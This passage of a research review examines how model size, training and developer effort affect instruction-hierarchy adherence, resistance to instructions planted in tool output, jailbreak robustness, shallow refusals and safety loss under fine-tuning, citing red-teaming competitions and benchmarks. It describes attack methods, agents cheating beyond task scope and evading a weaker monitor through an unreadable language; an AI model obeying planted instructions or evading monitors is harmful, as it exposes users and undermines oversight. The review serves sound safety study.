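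Scores from different years are also hard to compare because Google has repeatedly retrained Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close after 31 December 2026. After that, researchers comparing new models with old ones will have to score both with a different classifier.

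## Tests of instruction adherence across model sizes

Tests of instruction adherence check whether a model does what its instructions require, whereas tests of refusal and toxicity check whether it avoids certain content. Following instructions takes at least three abilities. The first is meeting stated format constraints, such as answering in under 100 words without using commas. IFEval measures this with constraints that a program can check. The second is ranking instructions by their source. If a developer's system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) requires every reply in the JSON data format and a user asks for plain prose, the model should keep to JSON. The third is keeping to a deployment policy throughout a long task. For example, an assistant with access to 100 patients' files might be allowed to open only the current user's.

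### Format constraints

Current models of very different sizes meet simple format constraints almost all the time. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as bulleted and numbered lists. When a prompt contained only one constraint from a pair, every model scored about 94% or higher. The models included three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, the largest roughly ten times the size of the smallest. Testing one constraint at a time is therefore too easy to reveal much about the effect of size.

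Adding constraints makes instructions harder to follow. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that test cases became significantly more difficult when the system message also contained a list of banned words. A small difference in reliability on each constraint can become a large one when a model must meet many at once. If one model meets each constraint 94% of the time and another 99%, and failures are independent, the first will meet ten constraints at once about 54% of the time and the second about 90%.

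There is reason to expect instruction adherence to depend on capability more directly than refusal does. A model only has to recognise that a plainly harmful request is harmful to refuse it, but to follow its instructions it has to keep track of several rules over a long context, work out which apply and still do the task. Some of the tests in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* also require it to find the relevant text much earlier in the conversation and ignore the rest.

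### Conflicts between the developer and the user

Researchers call the order of priority among a model's inputs the instruction hierarchy. In *IHEval* (2025), the usual order is system messages, then user messages, then conversation history, then the output of tools such as web browsers.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues took pairs of opposing constraints and put one in the system message and the other in the user's message. The eight models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of replies, although all of them could meet the constraints separately. To test whether placing a constraint in the system message made a model more likely to follow it, the researchers also put both constraints in the user's message. They then subtracted the rate at which the model followed the first of these from the rate at which it followed the system message.

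For Gemma 4, the difference was −3 percentage points for the smallest model (E2B), +19 for the next (E4B) and +45 for the largest (31B). Only the two larger models gave the system message extra weight. The trend is clear, but it comes from three models whose training may have differed in other ways.

Size doesn't explain the results for the other models. Gemma 3 27B is much larger than E4B, but its difference was only +2 points. Its chat template, which marks who wrote each message, has no separate place for a system message and adds the text to the user's turn. Llama 3.1 8B had a difference of −29 points, so it followed instructions less often when they came from the system.

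Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B just before it began to reply. A simple classifier using these activations had 97% accuracy in predicting which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow, compared with 80% from the type of constraint and the wording style alone. Adding a particular pattern to the activations raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore follow the system message much more often than it normally does, which suggests that training is at least part of the problem. However, the experiment covered only four of the 41 conflicts, and two of the eight arrangements hardly improved.

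### OpenAI's 20B and 120B models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI released the two models together and trained them with similar methods. Both learned to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. A company that hosts the model can set its own rules in the system message, and a business building a product on the model writes the developer message. The table gives the share of tests each model passed.

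| Test | 20B | 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system message secret | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Withhold a phrase until a secret condition is met | 63.9% | 78.0% |
| Never say a phrase banned by the system message | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| Never say a phrase banned by the developer message | 66.1% | 90.9% |
| Protect a password in the system message | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| Protect a password in the developer message | 94.6% | 100.0% |
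| Resist known jailbreaks (range over four categories) | 96.0–98.2% | 97.9–99.3% |

The larger model did better on five of the six hierarchy tests, by up to 25 percentage points. On jailbreaks, it was never more than 2 points ahead. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that size affects adherence but not refusal.

The contrast between the jailbreak and hierarchy tests is weaker in odds than in percentage points. The smaller model's odds of failing were 1.2 to 2.8 times the larger model's on jailbreaks, and 1.5 to 2.7 times on three of the hierarchy tests. The ratio was clearly higher only for the phrase banned by the developer message, at 5.1 times. It is undefined for the developer's password, because the larger model never failed to protect it. On a harder set of conversations involving disallowed content, the larger model also did better in eight of 11 categories, by as much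 as 10 percentage points. Refusal therefore seems to depend on size too, and the jailbreak test was probably too easy to show it.

Both models did worse than OpenAI's o4-mini on most of the hierarchy tests but about as well on jailbreaks. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. Resistance to jailbreaks evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a model will put the developer's instructions first.

### Siblings from other developers

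*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some, the user asked the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a tool's output, such as an email or a web page, contained a conflicting instruction. The table shows the share of conflicts in which each model followed the higher-priority instruction, averaged with equal weight for every type of rule.

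| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 71.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The GPT-5 figures are for medium reasoning effort, and the Gemma figures are for versions that answer without reasoning first. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for these models, so their order by size is an assumption based on their product tiers.

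The smallest model in each family usually did worst, especially at resisting instructions in tool output. The exception was Qwen, whose larger model did worse on both types of conflict, though the two Qwen models also differ in design. The smallest Claude model, Haiku, resisted instructions in tool output far better than the much larger Qwen3 235B.

Both GPT-5 models could do the underlying tasks, so inability can't explain the gap between them. When nothing in the conversation conflicted, Nano passed 99.5% of the system-message tests and Mini 99.9%. McCauley and colleagues also took system rules that already warned the model against attempts to override them, and added set wording for refusals. To pass, a reply had to keep the original rule and use that wording. With this addition, Nano's pass rate fell from 92.4% to 63.7%, while Mini's rose from 92.5% to 99.0%.

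That fits the idea that small models have trouble keeping track of several instructions, but other results don't. Claude Opus 4.5's score also fell, from 98.8% to 83.9%, and the score of DeepSeek V3.1, one of the largest models in the study, fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Qwen3 235B's score improved. A model may also follow the original rule but refuse in its own words, which counts as a failure here but would seldom matter to a user.

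Reasoning before answering can make up for some of the difference in size. With reasoning, Gemma 4 26B-A4B's average over both types of conflict rose from 71.1% to 87.5%, slightly above the 85.0% for the 31B model without reasoning. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* likewise found that OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, followed system messages substantially better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first.

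### Instructions planted in documents

The skill that helps a model follow its developer's rules can also help it follow an attacker's instructions. To summarise an email, for example, a model has to read it closely enough to notice any instructions in it. A weak model may overlook an instruction planted by an attacker, or fail to carry it out. A stronger model is more likely to understand the instruction, and may obey it unless the model has learned that text from a tool has no authority.

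A model can perform tool tasks well and still rarely resist planted instructions. Qwen3 235B passed 97.9% of the tool tasks that contained no planted instruction, but resisted only 5.4% of planted instructions. Across all 32 configurations, models resisted planted instructions about format, such as a request to reply in another language, only 49.8% of the time on average. They followed the system message's format rules in 84.5% of cases where a user's instructions conflicted with those rules.

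Results from the two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 more directly support the idea that greater ability can make a model less resistant to planted requests. The reasoning version was much better than the version that answers immediately at ignoring planted requests to change the format (52.8% against 3.6%) or misreport information (75.8% against 23.5%). But it resisted only 46.2% of planted requests for unauthorised actions, against 82.3% for the other version. Its reasoning may have made it better at carrying out such actions, although McCauley and colleagues don't test this explanation. The effect isn't general, because reasoning improved the two Gemma models' resistance to every kind of planted request.

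Adding a warning about untrusted tool output to the system message gives some idea of whether a model could resist more planted instructions. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 resisted 31.0% of them without a warning and 88.9% with a detailed one. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same rate but reached only 35.2%. Grok could evidently distinguish planted instructions from legitimate ones when warned, so its low starting rate probably reflects its training more than a lack of ability. Nova may have lacked the ability, the training or both.

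Incompetence is less likely to be mistaken for safety in these results than in the small-model surveys. McCauley and colleagues counted empty replies as failures. When models had to choose their own tools, they reached the planted instruction in 98.3% of runs. The researchers also had a judge check 10,000 replies that had resisted a planted instruction, and about 96% of them had fully or substantially completed the user's task.

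### Keeping to a policy under attack

Long tasks with many rules should favour capable models most, but there is little evidence comparing sizes within a model family. OpenAI reports results for two model sizes on τ-Bench, in which a model handles customer requests by calling software functions. At the highest reasoning effort, the 20B model succeeded on 54.8% of retail tasks and 38.0% of airline tasks, while the 120B model succeeded on 67.8% and 49.2%. This gap is only indirect evidence about adherence, because OpenAI presents τ-Bench as a test of tool use, and a model can fail a task by choosing the wrong function without breaking any policy.

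*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test of deployment policies, though the test wasn't designed to compare model sizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it as a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings, each with its own tools and written policy. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Their goals included getting agents to leak private records, produce prohibited content and take forbidden actions, such as buying a firearm for a 14-year-old.

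Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Counted by session rather than by attempt, the success rate was 12.7% overall, 5.7% when participants attacked through the chat, and 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that the agent would read. The difference was greater for forbidden actions, at 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants eventually got every model to produce every type of behaviour they tried to elicit.

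Some attacks succeeded only on a technicality. One agent's policy banned French, and a participant passed the automatic check by having the agent repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Participants could appeal when the judges wrongly rejected an attack, but they had no reason to report one that the judges had wrongly accepted. The success rates may therefore be somewhat too high.

The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Since the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these rates show how often models break their policies under a skilled and persistent attacker, not with ordinary users.

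### The weak link with capability

More capable models in the competition were only slightly harder to break. The organisers compared each model's average failure rate against attacks made for other models with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The summary of Davies's talk, which presented data from the competition, gives R² = 0.097, so GPQA scores account for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.31). With around 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between slightly below zero and about 0.65, so the effect could still be substantial.

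Individual comparisons also suggest that capability isn't enough to make a model robust. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, but wasn't correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed considerably in robustness. Release date had little or no correlation with success rates. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust overall. Drawing partly on his team's expert red-teaming, Davies concludes that targeted work by developers has contributed more to robustness than greater capability has.

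The weak correlation is consistent with the larger differences between models of the same family in the hierarchy tests. All 22 models were among the most advanced of their time, so the competition provides almost no evidence about models small enough to run on a phone. Its participants could also adapt their attacks to each agent, whereas OpenAI and McCauley et al. used fixed tests. As in the small-model surveys, opposing effects of capability may also partly cancel out in the average.

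### Cheating without an attacker

Agents can also break their rules when nobody is attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Institute's tests never prompted models to cheat. Another language model checked the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions for violations. Because this monitor can miss some, the Institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

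Larger models could follow instructions more or less reliably than smaller ones, since a more capable agent may understand the rules better but also find more ways around them. A fair test would compare a large and a small model from the same family and generation on the same tasks, and measure how often each completed them honestly.

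## Training experiments that vary size or recipe

In a training experiment, researchers do some of the training themselves instead of comparing models as developers released them. They can give the same safety training to models of several sizes, or different safety training to copies of one model. They can then attribute a consistent difference to the factor they changed, so these experiments come closer than any other design to showing cause.

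The control is still imperfect because training settings that suit a large model may not suit a small one. Minor details can also affect the outcome. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

### Red-teaming models of three sizes

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared Anthropic models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They made four kinds of chat assistant at each size:

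- The plain model saw one example conversation before the user's message.
- The prompted model learned from 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked out the least harmful.
- The RLHF model came from reinforcement learning with the same preference model.

The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from these assistants. The crowdworkers didn't know which model they were talking to. After each of the 38,961 conversations, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The preference model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers recorded the worst score in each conversation.

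By that score, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to break overall, though the largest RLHF model matched them. Ganguli and colleagues think rejection sampling did well partly because its replies were evasive.

The crowdworkers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. This weakens the finding, because the RLHF models improved on the same score that reinforcement learning had trained them to maximise. The ratings were noisy: when reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. But each RLHF model had more than 2,000 conversations, so random disagreement should largely average out and is unlikely to have hidden a big effect.

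Training also changed with model size, because each RLHF model learned from a preference model of its own size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that larger preference models were more robust. The 52-billion-parameter assistant therefore probably had better training as well as more parameters.

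### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, isolated size more cleanly. They fine-tuned Pythia models, which share their pretraining data, as classifiers in ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added strings of odd text to the inputs and counted how often the answer changed from right to wrong. These tests needed no judge because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The researchers also left out examples that a model had already got wrong, so poor baseline accuracy did not affect the result.

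Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, an automatically tuned string fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, attacks succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 models were similarly mixed.

A later study of reward models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), also found no steady benefit from size. It compared three Skywork models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as the researchers knew, without any training against attacks. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

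Howe and colleagues also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had safety-trained. These did become steadily more robust from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the larger models learned more from their safety training, but Alibaba hasn't published enough detail to check that every size received the same training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family gave strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of computing power, but hardly any against one that needs little.

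### Fewer examples but more computing power

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

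Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness (they were more sample-efficient) but more computation in total (they were less compute-efficient), because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model. If a model is ten times as large, each training round takes roughly ten times as much computation, so a model that needs 40% as many rounds still uses about four times as much.

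*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed these results and estimated how the computing power *C* needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grows with the number of parameters *N*:

$$C \propto N^{b}$$

On the spam task, *b* was between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which model size the analysis left out. With *b* = 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times the computing power for adversarial training (10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4), but its pretraining takes ten times as much, so adversarial training is a smaller share of the total. On film reviews, *b* was about 0.35, with a wide margin of error. A developer can therefore make a small model robust for less money than a large one, but will need more examples to do it.

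These results suggest that size makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it. Size alone gave no reliable protection, but larger models learned more from each example. They were also more robust when the odd text moved from the end of the input to 90% of the way through. However, adversarial training neither widened nor narrowed whatever lead larger models started with, and no size was reliably robust when the odd text came at the start.

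Larger size didn't make up for training on the wrong attack either. When the researchers trained the models on random strings and tested them on machine-tuned strings, the attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, while larger models improved little. In the reanalysis, this training didn't bring the attack success rate below 10% for any model. All these results come from classifiers, and deciding whether an email is spam is much simpler than recognising a harmful request in conversation.

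Similarly, an earlier paper on chat assistants, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), found that modest measures to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless benefited larger models more.

### Small models with and without preference training

Three pairs of models in the survey by Wang and colleagues give a rough test of the training recipe at a fixed size. In each pair, one model had only supervised fine-tuning and the other also had direct preference optimization. The table gives their attack success rates, and the average covers direct requests and 11 jailbreaks.

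| Model | Training | Direct requests | Template with an adaptive search | Escalating conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | SFT | 18.6% | 65.7% | 47.1% | 41.7% |
| MiniCPM-2B | SFT and DPO | 45.7% | 80.0% | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | SFT | 61.4% | 38.6% | 37.1% | 53.3% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | SFT and DPO | 60.0% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | SFT | 41.4% | 35.7% | 44.3% | 55.7% |
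| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | SFT and DPO | 51.4% | 67.1% | 32.9% | 62.7% |

The average rose with DPO in all three pairs, by 7 to 19 percentage points. On direct requests, MiniCPM-2B complied with 13 of the 70 without DPO and 32 with it, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The first H2O-Danube pair barely differed, at 43 and 42, and the second differed by seven requests, which could easily be chance. The models with DPO were much more vulnerable to the template with an adaptive search, but the escalating conversation worked better on one, worse on another and equally well on the third.

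Wang and colleagues noticed that the models with DPO often began by refusing and then complied. They suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusal. If so, the cause is the data rather than DPO itself. To test this, they would have needed to train copies of one SFT model on preference data with and without safety examples, which they didn't do. Two of the three model pairs also come from one developer, so they aren't fully independent.

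DPO seems to have the opposite effect in some other models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on sensitive and harmless questions about the cultures of 16 countries. In the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families, the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and harmless questions grew after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. Yet Latif and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 give more unsafe answers. Both findings can be true, because a model may become more cautious about sensitive topics while complying with more harmful requests. Across 17 models, size had almost no correlation with the gap in refusal rates (r = 0.17).

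### Training small models to resist jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues also adversarially trained three of the weaker models in their survey, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters. They used only one attack in training, the template with an adaptive search, but tested the models on all the attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training stopped working entirely, and most of the machine-tuned suffixes almost never succeeded.

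These models had the same number of parameters afterwards, so a lack of parameters can't have been the main reason they failed so often before. But the protection was uneven. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the request still succeeded about 20% of the time. The escalating conversation worked almost as often as before, when it had succeeded on about 43% of requests. The models may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

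Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *EASE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tried a different recipe. Training a model to reason about safety before it answers can make it more robust, but the reasoning slows every reply, which is a serious drawback on a phone. EASE teaches a small model to reason only when it is likely to need to. The training has two stages:

1. The small model learns from safety reasoning written by a 14-billion-parameter model.
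2. The researchers find jailbreaks that the original small model failed to refuse. They train the new model to reason about similar prompts but to answer ordinary questions and refuse direct harmful requests straight away.

The table compares EASE with ordinary refusal training and with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about every request. It gives attack success rates on 2,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection.

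| Model | Original | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.79% | 23.26% | 11.70% | 6.90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.70% | 18.50% | 11.20% | 5.35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.50% | 12.73% | 11.10% | 3.35% |

Refusal training used the same harmful requests as EASE, so the gap between them comes mainly from the reasoning. EASE also stayed quick because the models reasoned selectively, on 78% to 81% of these jailbreaks, under 5% of direct harmful requests and none of the questions in three general tests. On a common-sense test, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 31 tokens per answer with EASE, 317 with deliberative alignment and 29 before either kind of training.

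The attack success rates may make EASE look somewhat more effective than it is, because its training data included other jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and the judge that scored the replies had also filtered the training examples. But on a separate set of requests with three other kinds of jailbreak, EASE cut success rates from 12–44% to 0–6%.

The two Qwen models provide another small test of whether training has more effect on larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model had a higher attack success rate than the 1.5-billion one at the start, but a lower rate after each kind of training, though the difference after deliberative alignment is too small to mean much. On harmful requests from real conversations, the larger model instead started out slightly safer and ended up slightly less safe after refusal training. Any added effect from the larger size is therefore weak here compared with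 the effect of the recipe.

### Does safety training cost small models more?

One argument that small models are harder to make safe is that they have little spare capacity. If a model uses most of its parameters to store basic knowledge and skills, safety training may damage those abilities or have little effect.

Bai and colleagues found some evidence of such damage by comparing models before and after RLHF on seven tests of language and knowledge. When the models answered without seeing examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models but raised that of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues call the loss an alignment tax and warn that studies using only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. They expect the difference is partly because larger models forget less of what they already know when they learn something new.

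This result is about general ability and doesn't show that the small models learned less about safety. A developer might limit safety training to protect a small model's test scores, but that would reflect the developer's choice about how much safety training to do as well as the model's limited capacity.

More recent small models seem to lose little general ability from safety training. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, refusal training lowered average accuracy on three general tests by about 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.1 for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest model lost the least, although three models are too few to establish a trend. With the EASE method, no model lost more than about 1.2 points on any test, so the loss depends heavily on the method. Larger models can lose ability too. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made large reasoning models safer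 but worse at reasoning.

Shi and colleagues provide better evidence of limited capacity. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on safety reasoning from several models and found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was a better teacher than a 32-billion-parameter one or the far larger DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that a small student can't follow reasoning that is too complex. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did worse because its reasoning was poor. The comparison used only 250 test prompts, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

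### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Safety training may also be fragile because it changes so little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest of answer} \mid \text{first token})$$

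Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second can stay close to 1, so if anything gets the model past its first token, the rest of the answer follows.

Common training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't usually begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

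Qi and colleagues tested a base version of Llama 2 7B with no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its reply with a brief apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that opens this way rarely goes on to help. They also compared the probabilities that base and chat models assigned to each token of a harmful answer, and found that these differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

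The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples that began with part of a harmful answer and switched to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When a test supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% afterwards. The success rate of attacks using a machine-tuned suffix fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the model remained almost as useful on ordinary tasks. The parameter count hadn't changed, so the shallowness came at least partly from the training recipe.

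Researchers still find the problem in more recent models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow. Its method spreads the training's effect over more of the reply by having the model assess the request before deciding whether to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the further a model got into a harmful answer, the more clearly its activations at certain inserted tokens showed that the content was harmful. The model evidently had information that could have led it to stop, but hadn't been trained to use it.

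Qi and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, so their results don't show whether refusals are shallower in smaller ones. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, after a reminder to behave responsibly, began to comply with an attack and then switched to a safer answer. A small model can evidently recover, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

### Do larger models lose their safety training faster?

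In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The larger models lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline slowed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if small models had too little capacity to retain safety training.

Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring stretches a little and the soft one a lot. In their theory, each dataset that a model has learned from acts like a spring, and a larger dataset is stiffer:

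$$F \propto |D_i| \times \Delta_i$$

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, Δᵢ is how far additional training moves the model away from that dataset, and *F* is the same for every dataset. If a model has learned from 1,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, additional training should disturb its safety behaviour about 1,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining. The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers say this assumption still needs testing.

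This account also fits Bai and colleagues' finding. If larger models hold on to their pretraining more firmly, they should lose less ability during safety training and return more readily to their earlier behaviour afterwards. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of bad data. That result would follow if larger models return more readily to their earlier behaviour, but also if they simply learn faster from any new examples, including unsafe ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity and shallow refusals among the current explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety.

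The evidence for an effect of size is limited, since Ji and colleagues compared only three models and left measuring the effect to future work. Their evidence also applies to people who can retrain a model, whereas most tests of small models consider people who can only write prompts. A large model could be harder to break with a prompt but easier to break by retraining.

Ji and colleagues also repeated the experiment on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, all with 1.1 billion parameters. The versions with more pretraining lost their safety faster at first. Newer models often have far more pretraining than older ones. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. If the pattern holds over that range, a newer small model could refuse more reliably than an older one when downloaded, yet lose its refusals sooner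 when a user fine-tunes it.

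## Capability and developer effort in deployed systems

Outside researchers can't retrain the most widely used chatbots, because developers keep the weights and most training details private. They can instead attack the finished product and measure how much work it takes to break. The result reflects every defence an attacker has to get past, including any safeguards outside the model.

### Hours of expert work

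Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier system and more than 7 hours to get them from the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

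The Institute's experts used a public attack on the earlier system but had to develop their own for the later one. The factor of 40 is therefore the ratio of the time they took to invent a new attack to the time they took to apply a known one. If the first developer had blocked that single public attack, breaking its system might have taken much longer. The improvement still matters, because many attackers can only copy what others have found, and the Institute expects a novice to need far more time than its experts.

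The Institute's times also vary by developer and by kind of harm. The table combines the Institute's comparison with the approximate figures Davies gave in his talk.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

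Attacks succeeded about as quickly on models with downloadable weights as on poorly defended closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. All the models in Wang and colleagues' survey have this problem, whatever their size.

The Institute concludes that differences between systems usually come from how much effort a company has put into its defences and which systems it gives the best ones. The improvement in biology followed new safety training, real-time monitoring and quicker repair of universal jailbreaks. Capability explained little of the variation in robustness in the Institute's public competition. Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring program can't read, an attacker can use it to converse with the model unnoticed.

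This judgement is well informed, because the Institute has worked with several companies on their safeguards, but outsiders can't check it. The published comparisons cover only a few unnamed systems, so readers can't tell whether the more robust system was also the more capable one. The Institute doesn't publish a measure of effort either. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and a single time for each system gives no estimate of the margin of error. The Institute tested some systems before release or with different safeguards from the public version.

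The Institute intended to publish regular editions, but by late November 2026 its website had not listed a second. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours experts spend finding jailbreaks will be harder to interpret if software can do much of the searching.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares named systems using the same attacks on each. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The requests in these attacks concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

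To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on a few requests and kept only the jailbreaks that worked at least half the time. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five areas.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
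| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by FAR.AI, reports that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It estimates the cost at $14,000 or more for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

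A general lack of capability probably doesn't explain the gap, since all six models were recent flagships. Timm and colleagues also asked the models whether the requests were harmful. Every model identified almost all the chemistry and explosives requests as harmful, even though experts had found some of them ambiguous, and refused them when no jailbreak was used. Grok and Gemini could therefore identify harm in plain requests, although identifying it in disguised ones may take more skill.

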